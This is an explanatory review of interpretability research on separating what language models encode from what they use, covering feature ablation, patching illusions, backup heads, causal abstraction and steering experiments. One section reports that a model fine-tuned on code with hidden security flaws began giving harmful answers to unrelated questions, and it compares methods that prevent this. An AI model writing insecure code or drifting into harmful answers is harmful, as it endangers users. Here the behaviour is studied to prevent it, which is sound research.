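SHIFT's ablations removed the classifier's reliance on gender thoroughly enough that the removal survived retraining. But the experiment can't show that SHIFT is better than a simple alternative, or that it would work on a cue that isn't tied to a short list of words. If SHIFT succeeded here only because it amounted to deleting pronouns, it may well fail wherever deleting words fails. The 84.0% from the 45 later features is only weak evidence against that explanation, since those features could be passing on what the embedding layer had detected.

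The best argument for SHIFT is that it can expose a cue nobody suspected. Someone must think of gender before deleting gendered words, whereas a person going through 67 features would notice that most of them respond to "he", "she" and first names. I expect this to matter more in practice than a few points of accuracy, but the experiment did not test it because the researchers chose gender as the cue themselves.

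Later work moved to other data but also made the method less distinctive. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) automates SHIFT and extends it to Amazon reviews, with product categories and ratings as the two labels. In one version a language model judges the features. In another, a probe trained to predict the unwanted cue selects them, which requires labels for the cue and so assumes that someone already knows about it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the ablation achieves:

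score = (accuracy after ablation − original accuracy) / (accuracy with ideal training − original accuracy)

For the original Pythia experiment this would be (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86.

Researchers have used a benchmark based on this score to compare autoencoders, assuming that a better autoencoder allows a cleaner removal. Chanin (2026) tested this assumption in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, using artificial activations whose true features are known. A perfect autoencoder, built from the true features, scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones. When the benchmark ablated 50 or more features, better autoencoders tended to get lower scores. On a real language model, two of four autoencoders scored worse the longer they trained, even at the usual setting of 10 features. Chanin recommends avoiding the benchmark. His results mean that successfully removing a cue is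 poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's real features, though they don't cast doubt on the accuracies in the Pythia experiment.

### Recognising a group without stereotyping it

A profession classifier doesn't need gender information, so removing all of it does no harm. A general language model does need it, for instance to translate a sentence about a woman into a language with gendered adjectives. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) asked whether ablation could reduce a model's stereotypes while leaving its ability to recognise gender and race intact.

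They gave Gemma-2-9B lists of eight names or eight professions and told it to assign each a gender or a race. Names have a right answer in their dataset, so accuracy measures recognition. Professions don't, so they measured how far the model's answers were from an even split:

skew = Σ P(c) × log [P(c) / R(c)]

P(c) is the share of answers with label c, and R(c) is the share it would have in an even split. The skew is 0 if the model gives every label equally often and grows as the answers concentrate on a few labels.

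They chose the features to ablate in two ways, taking 100 per layer each time. The first was by estimated effect on the model's answer, as in SHIFT, and the second was by how closely a feature's activation correlated with the gender or race label. These criteria roughly match the distinction between what a model uses and what it encodes. The table gives the results for features selected on the lists of names.

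| Ablated features | Accuracy on names | Skew on professions |
|---|---|---|
| Gender: none | 87.3% | 0.686 |
| Gender: largest effect | 88.0% | 0.644 |
| Gender: highest correlation | 87.5% | 0.656 |
| Race: none | 94.9% | 0.910 |
| Race: largest effect | 92.9% | 0.599 |
| Race: highest correlation | 95.2% | 1.125 |

For race, ablating the features with the largest effects reduced the skew by 34% and lowered accuracy on names by two points. Ablating the features that best encoded race, as measured by correlation, increased the skew. For gender, ablating the features with the largest effects reduced the skew by only 6%, so it did not remove the bias.

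The same approach backfired on education. The model assigned a level of education to each profession, and the researchers compared its answers with US labour statistics instead of an even split. Ablating the features with the largest effects increased the mismatch by 75%, because the model then answered "Bachelor" for almost every profession. Ablating the most correlated features reduced the mismatch by 31%.

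Shan and Mueller conclude that stereotyping and recognition rely on independent mechanisms, but the evidence seems thin to me. When they reversed the format, so that the model wrote the label before the name or profession, ablations for race made it both worse at recognising names and more biased. If the mechanisms were separate, the order of the words shouldn't matter so much. The features with the largest effects also seem unlikely to encode a stereotype. They responded to dates, technical terms and programming syntax, among other things, and a person following SHIFT would probably not have linked them to race or gender. Shan and Mueller suggest that the model treats formal language as a sign of competence, and competence as a sign of race or gender. But the features could also have a more general function, such as keeping the answers in the required format. Ablating features chosen by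 effect made the model's output about 30% less predictable to another language model on average, which Shan and Mueller take as a sign of messier formatting.

Results on ordinary sentences were more encouraging. Winogender tests whether a model can identify whom a pronoun refers to, and in 240 of its 720 sentences the pronoun goes against the stereotype for the occupation. Ablating gender features with large effects raised accuracy on these 240 sentences from 69.6% to 79.6%, and slightly raised accuracy overall. Ablating features chosen by correlation raised accuracy on the 240 sentences to 78.6%, so this test gives little reason to prefer either way of choosing features.

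### Removing a concept during training

SHIFT repairs a classifier that has already learned the wrong cue. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) proposed preventing the model from learning it through *concept ablation fine-tuning*. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples. At every training step, the method removes the unwanted concept's direction from the activations, as amnesic probing does. Training then can't reduce the error by relying on that direction, so the model has to fit the examples another way.

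Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, compare its results with those of their own method. The test uses a language model with 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned on code with hidden security flaws. The model learns to write such code, but it also starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. The aim is to prevent the harmful answers while keeping the narrow skill, even though that skill would be undesirable outside an experiment.

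| Training method | Harmful answers | Code with flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| Concept ablation, directions from principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| Concept ablation, directions from sparse autoencoders | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' method | 0.0% | 92.3% |

Principal components are the directions along which activations vary most. Concept ablation using these directions eliminated most of the harmful answers but lowered the task score by nine points. The model wrote flawed code 39.9% of the time without any fine-tuning, so even with ablation it learned most of the skill.

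The method has worked less well elsewhere. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines how fine-tuning on a narrow subject changes a model's activations, and tests whether concept ablation prevents the resulting biases. Ablation reduced the biases modestly, but substantial bias remained in every model. But the ablation covered only the middle layer, so training could still have built up the same bias in other layers.

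Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object to deleting the concept in the first place. The original model may have good uses for it, and the fault lies in the new link between the concept and the task. Their method first fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way and finds the dominant pattern in how each weight matrix changed. It then discards that model and trains again from the start, removing from every update the part that follows this pattern:

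g′ = g − (uᵀ g v) u vᵀ

Here g is the proposed update to a matrix of weights, and u and v are the output and input directions of the dominant pattern. The activations don't change, so the model can still use the concept as it did before. With the biographies, the language model could still encode that a person is a woman, but training would be prevented from turning that into evidence that she is a nurse.

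Like SHIFT, the method needs no labels for the unwanted cue. But it assumes that the cue changes the weights more coherently than the task does, which is plausible when every example shares the same malicious tone and the task covers many kinds of security flaw. With a narrower task, the dominant pattern could be the task itself, and the method would then block what the training was meant to teach. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues therefore advise inspecting the pattern before removing it, which again requires human judgment.

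## Name prediction in GPT-2: when causal tests mislead

SHIFT ranks features by the estimated effect of setting each one to zero. Like most of the methods so far, it relies on an intervention to separate what a model uses from what it merely encodes. But patching can make a direction look used when it isn't, and ablating a component can fail to show that the model uses it. Researchers have found both errors in one small task.

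In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, completes sentences like "John and Mary went to the shop; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated one 99.3% of the time. The right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the repeated name's, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

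Much of the work happens in *attention heads*, which copy information from one word's position to another's. GPT-2 small has 144 of them, and Wang and colleagues traced the answer mainly to 26. In outline:

1. Some heads detect that a name has occurred before.
2. Others pass on which name it was, mostly by signalling whether it came first or second.
3. Three *name mover heads* use this signal to attend to the other name and copy it to the output.

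Tests with edited inputs support this account. When the researchers added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, so that both names occurred twice, the model preferred "John" 23% of the time. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the model preferred "John" only 0.4% of the time.

### Switching on a direction that was always off

The signal in the second step is binary, so a single direction could carry it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how a search for that direction can go wrong.

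Suppose one part of a network has two activations, x and y. Activation x is 1 if the repeated name came first and −1 if it came second, but no later computation reads it. Activation y drives the output, but it is 0 on every real sentence. To patch along a direction v of length 1, a researcher moves the activations h along v until they match the source's position on it:

h′ = h + [(h_source − h)·v] v

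Suppose the source has activations (1, 0), the target has activations (−1, 0), and we patch along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The source minus the target is (2, 0), and its dot product with v is √2. The patch therefore adds √2 × v = (1, 1) to the target, which changes it from (−1, 0) to (0, 1).

| Patch | Activations | Output (y) |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| x only | (1, 0) | 0 |
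| y only | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Both activations | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Along (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |

The patch moves the activations along the diagonal by an amount that depends on the difference in x, so it also changes y. The output then changes as if the model had been using the direction to track the order of the names. But replacing both activations with their values from the source doesn't change the output.

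A researcher probably wouldn't pick this diagonal by hand, but a common method called *distributed alignment search* can find it automatically. The method trains a direction until patching along it changes the output as intended, whether or not the model normally relies on that direction.

### Names and facts

Makelov and colleagues ran this search in two places, both between the heads that send the order signal and the heads that read it. The first was an MLP layer, a layer of neurons that processes each word's activations separately. Earlier work had found that this layer contributed little to the task. A weight matrix turns its 3,072 neuron activations into only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on anything later, which leaves many possible choices for an unread x. The second was the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

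The patches came from sentences with the two names in the opposite order. In the table, a shift of 100% means the model no longer preferred the right name on average, and a higher figure means it preferred the wrong one. "Readable part" is what remains of the direction after removing the part that the later computation cannot read. For the residual stream, the removed part is the one that the name mover heads cannot read.

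| What was patched | Shift towards the wrong name | Wrong name chosen |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: direction found | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: readable part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: all activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream: direction found | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: readable part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream: all activations | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction behaves like the diagonal in the example. Most of its effect disappears without the unreadable part, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthens the right answer. The residual stream direction passes both checks. It is also close to the direction that most changes which name the name mover heads attend to. Their cosine similarity is 0.78, on a scale where identical directions score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0.03.

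The MLP result held on test sentences with different names, objects and wording from the training ones, so it isn't just overfitting to particular sentences. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, which contain no learned information about the order of names, and found a direction with an even stronger effect.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern with facts. In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, patching along a trained direction could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Patching either the readable part alone or the whole MLP layer had almost no effect. This may explain why a method for editing facts by changing a model's weights worked even in layers that did not seem to store the fact. They showed that such an edit is roughly equivalent to an intervention along one direction, so it too could work by switching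 on a pathway that is normally inactive.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). Several of them had developed distributed alignment search, and they regard these directions as real discoveries about how networks spread information across neurons.

Wu and colleagues also argued that the test can reject a sound direction. Their example is a toy network from Makelov and colleagues' paper, with activations (x, 0, x) and an output equal to twice the second activation plus the third. The third activation carries x to the output, and patching it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. Wu and colleagues removed the unreadable part of (0, 0, 1), which leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and calculated that patching with this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of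 5.

But that vector has a length of about 0.45, and the patching formula requires a length of 1. Wu and colleagues say rescaling it would make the result worse, but rescaling gives an output of 5, so the third activation passes the test. The misleading direction (1, 1, 0) also passes, because its readable part points the same way. The test therefore can't separate the two directions in this network, which is a real weakness, though not the one in the reply.

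There is a better argument for their view, which Makelov and colleagues themselves acknowledge. The two activations in the first example can be described by their sum, s = x + y, and their difference, d = x − y. The output is then (s − d)/2. On real sentences, s and d both equal x, so both carry the order of the names and their effects on the output cancel. Patching along the diagonal changes s but not d. The model therefore uses s, if using something means that changing it while holding the rest fixed changes the output.

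Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that MLP layers generally contain such cancelling pairs. Even if they do, s and d always change together in real sentences, so this part of the network never passes the order of the names to the output. A claim about s can therefore be true even when the corresponding claim about the order of the names is false.

Wu and colleagues' objections to the evidence are partly convincing. They consider a direction that flips 4.2% of answers a failure to find anything, and point out that a drop in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a shift of about 50% without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues respond that several components often contribute to an answer, and that three contributions of this size would be enough to change it. The share of flipped answers seems the better measure for testing the claim that a single direction holds the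 order of the names, but it would miss too much when a direction makes only a partial contribution.

For facts, the patches often did flip the answer, but each direction was trained on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only return the answer from the source, and would probably not work for other facts. The two groups largely agree on where GPT-2 keeps the order of the names. Wu and colleagues' own search flipped about 70% of answers in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer.

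### Backup heads

The opposite error appeared when Wang and colleagues ablated all three name mover heads at once, replacing their activations with averages from sentences containing three unrelated names. They expected the model to fail, but its preference for the right name fell by only 5% because other heads had taken over. They picked out the eight with the most influence after the ablation and called them *backup name mover heads*. Four already behaved much like name movers before the ablation, while the others did various things, such as copying both names equally.

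To measure how much later components compensate, *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* compares the total effect of an ablation with the loss of the head's own contribution:

self-repair = change in the right word's logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head adds 0.5 directly to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In tests on a million words and word fragments of ordinary text, many later heads in several models showed self-repair. Sometimes ablating a helpful head even improved the prediction.

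Possibly 30% of this self-repair occurs because the model divides its activations by a measure of their overall size before producing its output. Removing a head usually makes the activations smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the other contributions become slightly larger. Suppose the right word has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the ablation enlarges the other contributions by 2%. The remaining 9.5 becomes 9.69, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed what it does.

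Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup heads came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, since *The Hydra Effect* reports similar compensation in models trained without it. The backup heads also copy names in some ordinary text without any ablation. They may copy less in this task because earlier heads have already copied the name.

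Ahmad and colleagues also used this task to test their own explanation, that some components constantly oppose the main signal. Seven of the ten heads they could test responded in proportion to how much of the signal was removed, and all seven opposed it. This suggests that much of the apparent backup came from heads opposing the signal less as it weakened, although the other three heads did not fit the pattern.

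Wang and colleagues proposed a test of *completeness* to look for hidden redundancy. Suppose a model has two identical mechanisms and needs only one. A researcher who finds the first can reproduce the model's behaviour with it and may think the account complete. The test removes the same components from the proposed account and from the whole model. When the first mechanism is removed, the model should fail according to the account, but it still works because it has the second.

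The 26-head account passed tests that removed random subsets or whole groups of heads. But a search for the worst subset found one where the account and the model differed by 3.09, which is large compared with the model's original preference of 3.56 for the correct name. Matching the model's performance is a poor substitute for this test, because a smaller set of heads that left out the backups matched the model more closely than the full set did (a gap of 0.1 instead of 0.46).

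### Activations that no sentence produces

In the diagonal example, the patch set y to 1, although y is 0 on every real sentence. The network's behavior in that state was never tested during training. Similarly, the output of GPT-2's MLP layer barely distinguished the two name orders normally, but distinguished them strongly after the patch.

Ablation has the same problem. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* warns that ablation may create activations that no input could produce, and that some self-repair may be a side effect of this. Setting activations to zero is particularly risky. For one head in a small model, zeroing reduced the overall size of the activations on every word tested, while substituting the head's activations from other text reduced it on 91% of words.

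Ahmad and colleagues' dose scale shows how far out of range an ablation can go. If a neuron's activation is a on the original input and a′ on the contrasting one, setting it to v gives a dose of

λ = (2v − a − a′) / (a − a′)

If a neuron has an activation of 5 on a true statement and 4 on its false partner, leaving it at 5 gives a dose of +1 and swapping in 4 gives −1. Setting it to zero gives −9, far beyond what the false statement would produce. Replacing it with its average over the whole dataset can also be extreme; if that average is 3, the dose is −3. These doses become more extreme as the difference between the two activations shrinks, and the researcher may never notice. Swapping in activations from a matched input keeps each neuron within its natural range, although the combination with the rest of the network may still be new.

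### Fitting any algorithm to any network

Researchers often want to show that a network carries out a particular algorithm, not only that a direction matters. Under *causal abstraction*, an algorithm describes a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect on the answer as changing the corresponding part of the network. For name prediction, the algorithm could have one variable, which records whether the names occur in the order A, B, A or A, B, B. The algorithm outputs B in the first case and A in the second.

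To test this, researchers need an *alignment map*, a reversible function that converts the activations into new coordinates, some of which represent the variable. They swap those coordinates between two sentences, convert the result back into activations and run the rest of the network. The score is the share of swaps after which the network outputs the algorithm's answer. Distributed alignment search uses linear maps, but the definition also allows nonlinear ones.

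Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without some such restriction, any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that solves that task. The main conditions, which are fairly realistic, are that different inputs always give different activations and that every layer has some activations that lead to each possible answer. If the activations identify the input, a flexible enough map can compute the algorithm's variable and store it in a coordinate. After a swap, the map can convert the coordinates into whichever activations make the network give the required answer. The test can therefore succeed because of what the map computes, even if the network doesn't compute the variable itself.

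Sutter and colleagues found that the problem also arises in practice. They tested Pythia language models of several sizes, of which only the larger ones learn the name task. With a flexible map, they matched the algorithm perfectly to models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map scored nearly 100% on it throughout training. A linear map's score roughly followed the model's own improvement and approached 100% only at the end.

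The proof guarantees that a map exists, but not that researchers can learn it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues describe the map as an extreme form of overfitting. In a different task, even their flexible map did no better than about 50% for one of three algorithms. But the random models did well on sentences not used to train the map, so testing on new sentences of the same kind is not enough.

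Restricting the search to linear maps helps, but Makelov and colleagues got an effect from random MLP weights using only a single direction. A random network is therefore a useful control for both linear and nonlinear maps, just as random labels are for a probe. If a map scores as well on the random network as on the trained one, its score is weak evidence about what the trained network learned.

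### Matching the claim to the test

In their February 2026 paper, Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state exactly which quantity they are estimating, which interventions they allow and which other explanations would fit the same results. They sort claims into three ascending levels: what a probe can read, what an intervention changes on average, and what would have happened on one particular input if something had been different (a *counterfactual* claim). Evidence at one level does not establish a claim at the next. Like Heimersheim and Nanda, they recommend testing whether a component is necessary as well as sufficient.

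In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half were judged to be claims that could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. The count depends on how one reads common verbs such as "encodes", which the study treats as potentially a strong causal claim. A reader who takes "encodes" to mean only that a probe can recover the information would find fewer problems.

They also suggest checking whether an intervention still works in a new setting. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) did this in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asking Llama-3.1-8B questions such as what month comes six months after August. They concluded that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, rather than moving around the circle formed by its activations for the months.

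They used distributed alignment search to find where the model holds the result, training separately on months and on ordinary sums, and then patched between the two tasks. Patching from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February", and such patches worked about as often as the model correctly answers comparable questions without patching. Patching from a month question into a sum never produced a month, and more than 60% of the time it produced the expected number or that number plus 100.

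The transfer is much better evidence than success on the original task, because a direction that only returned the source's answer would have produced "February" in the sum. The circle was readable at the word "August" but did not reliably appear at the position where the model answers until several layers after the addition, so the model evidently encodes the circle without using it to add.

Feucht and colleagues also trained probes on ordinary sums and used them to steer the answers about months. This worked only after they made the relevant part of the activations ten times its normal size. The patches are more convincing because the swapped-in activations came from real prompts.

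## Large language models: concepts that can be read but do not control behaviour

Gamblers tend to take bigger risks while they are losing but still at the table, hoping to get back to zero, and smaller risks once they have paid up and closed the account. Economists call this the *realization effect*, because a loss exists only on paper until the gambler settles it. The usual explanation is that people judge the next bet together with any account that is still open, which makes a chance to break even very attractive.

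In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) tested whether language models gamble as people do. They gave 25 models short gambling stories and asked for the next wager, from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs, and a risk level from 1 to 5. The answers depended on how the story described the outcome, but models bet more after larger realized losses, whereas people bet less.

### Reading whether an account is open

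A model could distinguish open accounts from closed ones even if it fails to copy people. To check, Walsh and Barkett recorded the layer 18 activations of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, on 756 pairs of prompts. Each pair had a paper version and a realized version, and the subjects ranged from casinos to expense claims. They then calculated a direction v by subtracting the average activation for the paper versions from the average for the realized versions.

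They then checked whether the realized version of each new pair lay further along v than the paper version. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Prompts | Pairs | Realized version further along v |
|---|---|---|
| Used to calculate v | 756 | 89.2% |
| New | 756 | 91.1% |
| New, asking for a bet or an investment | 324 | 80.6% |
| Written by another model | 28 | 92.9% |
| Written by another model, asking for a bet or an investment | 12 | 75.0% |

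So Gemma encodes the difference, although v may track a broad contrast between "open" and "closed" wording rather than anything specific to gambling.

### Pushing the model towards "realized"

Walsh and Barkett then used v for steering. They rescaled it to a length of 1, multiplied it by a chosen strength and added it at the last position of the text. They used 648 prompts that asked for a bet or an investment, and about 480 of these at each strength gave usable answers both with and without steering.

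| Strength | Average change in wager (francs) | Average change in risk level |
|---|---|---|
| −50 (towards paper) | +11.80 | +0.094 |
| +50 (towards realized) | +7.24 | +0.013 |
| +75 | +8.21 | −0.025 |
| +100 | +15.24 | −0.050 |
| +150 | +12.80 | −0.080 |

The median change was zero in every case. If v controlled the wager, opposite pushes should have had opposite effects, but the average wager rose slightly with both. The risk level does fall steadily down the table. This might be a real but tiny effect, though it is hard to tell because Walsh and Barkett give no margins of error.

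Pairs that lay further apart along v hardly differed more in their wagers. The correlation was 0.07 for wagers and 0.00 for risk levels.

Walsh and Barkett argue that the pushes weren't too weak, because a push of −50 would then have reversed the effect. But a push too weak to affect the answer wouldn't reverse it either. A better argument is that the two versions of a betting prompt lay 137 apart along v on average. If that figure also uses a v of length 1, the two strongest pushes were about as large as that difference.

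They also tried steering on an easier task, labelling each story REALIZED or PAPER. Steering at +100 raised the share of REALIZED answers from 14.0% to 19.8%, and steering at −100 lowered it to 12.0%. The task was meant to show that the steering method works at all, but the effect was small, and a mistake had duplicated the instructions in some prompts. Without steering, Gemma got only 52.0% of the labels right, so its answers barely reflected a distinction that was easy to read from its activations.

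### Medical mistakes and the direction of cause

Two other studies from 2026 found a similar gap between reading and steering, and also tried erasing the direction. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied mistakes on medical exam questions. Llama-3.1-8B answered each of 10,178 questions ten times, writing out its reasoning. Liu called a wrong answer "overthinking" if the model got the same question right in at least six of the ten attempts, and tried to steer the model away from such mistakes.

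In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) asked models yes-or-no questions about cause and effect in stories that contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. The models often answered according to common sense instead of the story.

| | Gambling | Medical mistakes | Direction of cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma 3 4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Items in the steering test | 648 | 1,273 | 80 |
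| Accuracy of reading | 80.6% | 71.6% | 99.4% |
| Effect of steering | Median change of zero | −0.2 points of accuracy | At most 2.5 points of accuracy |
| Effect of erasing the direction | Not tested | −3.6 points of accuracy | 96% less difference between paired questions |

The medical probe was weak. It had to distinguish overthinking from other mistakes, and always answering "other" would have scored 66.7%. It identified only 34% of the overthinking cases. It also used activations from the end of the finished answer. A probe using activations from the end of the question, before the model had written anything, scored 54.4%, where guessing would score 50%. The first probe may therefore have been detecting traces of a mistake the model had already made.

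Liu tried 29 versions of steering, and none reliably improved accuracy. The steering was strong enough to change between 38% and 56% of the answers in the three versions that Liu examined in detail, and the same code could also steer refusals. A likely problem is that each steering direction was an average over many questions, so it contained no information about whether the right answer to a particular question was, say, B or D.

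Erasing the overthinking direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while erasing each of ten random directions separately raised it by an average of 0.3 points. So the model seems to use something along the overthinking direction. Liu found that this direction largely coincides with a general difference between right and wrong answers, and suspects that it overlaps with computations the model needs to produce any answer. If so, pushing along it would disturb the reasoning as well as the mistake. Liu acknowledges that the direction could itself be a necessary part of correct reasoning.

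In the study of causes, probes were at least 96.9% accurate on nine models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, while the models' own answers were right only 35.0% to 52.5% of the time. Probes trained on random labels scored 64% to 69%, so memorisation alone could not explain the real probes' accuracy. But the real probes depended partly on wording, and one trained on a single phrasing of the questions averaged 67.2% on other phrasings.

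Ding and Zhang tested whether Qwen used the direction by comparing its output on pairs of questions such as "does smoking cause cancer?" and "does cancer cause smoking?". Erasing the direction removed 96% of the difference between the two outputs, across 30 pairs that agreed with common sense. Erasing a random direction had no clear effect. This is good evidence that Qwen used the direction, at least for those questions.

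Steering along the same direction had no detectable effect on accuracy, but the test could easily have missed one because, with only 80 questions, the margin of error was about 11 points. Accuracy was also a poor measure. The right answer was "yes" to 47.5% of the questions, so steering that changed every answer to "yes" would have left accuracy close to where it started.

Ding and Zhang then copied the whole activation at the last position from a matched common-sense question, which corrected 57% of the 42 answers that Qwen had got wrong. However, they did this at layer 27 of a 28-layer model, where the activation may already contain the other question's answer.

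Qwen got 26.3% right when asked plainly whether one thing caused the other, and 98.8% when asked to choose between two arrows labelled A and B. The model can evidently use the information to choose between arrows, but mostly fails to use it when asked the plain question.

### Why later layers may ignore a direction

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, propose a general explanation for why some directions steer better than others. They measure how strongly a model expresses a concept by P, the total probability it gives to words associated with that concept. For a small push along a direction, they show that

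change in P ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

A push changes the logit of every word the model might produce next. *Capacity* is the standard deviation of these changes across words, with likely words given more weight. A push that raises every logit equally has zero capacity because it doesn't change the probabilities. *Responsiveness* is √(P(1 − P)), which is largest when P is 50% and close to zero when the concept is almost impossible or almost certain. *Alignment* is the correlation, from −1 to 1, between the logit changes and whether each word belongs to the concept.

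Suppose the next word must be "green" or "blue", and the concept is "green":

| Probability of "green" | Change in logits (green, blue) | Capacity | Responsiveness | Alignment | Change in P per unit of push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | (+1, −1) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
| 50% | (+1, +1) | 0 | 0.5 | Undefined | 0 |
| 50% | (−1, +1) | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 1% | (+1, −1) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | +0.02 |

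The *hand* number in the phone-weighted detector is an extreme case, with a capacity of zero.

Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models' sensitivity was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, or about 1% of the dimensions. Directions found by ordinary probes had only 38% more capacity than random ones, compared with 90% more for directions calculated as differences between averages. Training a probe favours any direction that helps separate the examples, even if later layers barely respond to it.

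Probe directions often do affect a model's predictions, though. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) measured how sensitive a model's prediction error was to the directions that probes had found for 12 properties of language, such as part of speech. In 90% of measurements on Pythia-1B after the first few dozen training steps, the error was more sensitive to these directions than to those of control probes. For some properties, this sensitivity peaked early in training and then fell, even though the probes remained just as accurate.

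Steering depends on responsiveness and alignment as well as capacity. In Shafran and Geva's tests, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%, while low alignment could make steering suppress the concept. As long as the text stayed fluent, steering mostly favoured words the model might have written anyway, with about 94.5% of the added probability going to words that were already among the likeliest 2.5%.

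Alignment depends on where the push is applied. In one prompt, box A was blue and box B was green, and the model had to give the colour of box A. Shafran and Geva estimated that pushing towards "green" at the earlier word "green" would raise that answer 3.2 times as much as pushing at the last position. The last position had more than three times the capacity but much lower alignment (0.14 compared with 0.88). Walsh and Barkett pushed only at the last position, so their experiment could have missed a similar effect at an earlier word.

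### Building a causal probe

Shafran and Geva used these results to build what they call *causal probes*. These are ordinary linear probes that may use only directions to which the rest of the model responds strongly:

1. Run the model on texts that express the concept and on neutral texts. At each position, calculate how sensitive the next word and up to seven later words are to a small change in the activations.
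2. Average these sensitivities and keep the 128 independent directions with the highest values. The models have 3,584 or 4,096 dimensions.
3. Train a linear probe to tell the two kinds of text apart. After each update, remove any part of its weights w that lies outside those directions:

w ← QQᵀw

The columns of Q are the 128 directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others.

A language model rated the text steered with each probe for fluency and for how clearly it expressed the concept, and the two ratings were combined into one score. The median improvement in this score over ordinary probes was 118% for Gemma, 57% for Qwen, 23% for Mistral and 17% for Llama. Accuracy at detecting the concept fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. The ordinary probes therefore relied partly on directions that helped detect the concept but did little to steer the text.

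The comparison with ordinary probes overstates how well causal probes steer, because causal probes often did only about as well as a simple difference between averages. Walsh and Barkett already used such a difference, as did Liu in many of the medical tests, so the low capacity of probe directions doesn't readily explain their failures. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) also cautions that earlier evidence that probes detect better and differences between averages steer better came from different models and measures.

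A causal probe can also pick up the wrong concept. An ordinary probe for "hand" trained on the toy detector's pictures will probably have the weights (1, 1). Restricting it to what the phone-weighted detector responds to changes the weights to (1, 0). The new probe still labels every training picture correctly and steers the detector well, but it responds only to phones. A researcher who trusted its label would wrongly conclude that the detector uses hands.

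### Steering a model into another language

Steering clearly works for output language. For *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) ran translated sentence pairs through seven models with about 1 to 27 billion parameters. At each layer, he identified the main directions of variation in the activations and chose the one that best separated the two languages. Adding this direction changed the output language in every model.

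The table shows the share of Chinese characters in the output of Qwen 3.5-2B when steered at layer 18.

| Intervention | From English to Chinese | From Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Language direction | 99.4% | 0.1% |
| Random direction, same size of push | 2.7% | 86.6% |

Without steering, the figures were almost zero and 89.0%. The random directions show that a push of this size is not enough on its own to change the language.

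Ablation gave a different result. Srivastav removed the language direction from one layer at a time while the model was writing Chinese. The output stayed close to 89% Chinese after removal from early and middle layers, but fell to 17.6% after removal from layer 24, the last layer. Srivastav reads the drop as the model defaulting to English, and does not conclude that the direction is strictly necessary for representing language.

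Before the last layers, then, the direction can influence the language but is not necessary for it. The same was true of the hand in the even-weighted detector. Other directions may also carry the language, and the Chinese text in the prompt is still available to later layers. Those layers may also compensate for the loss of the direction, as the backup heads did in GPT-2.

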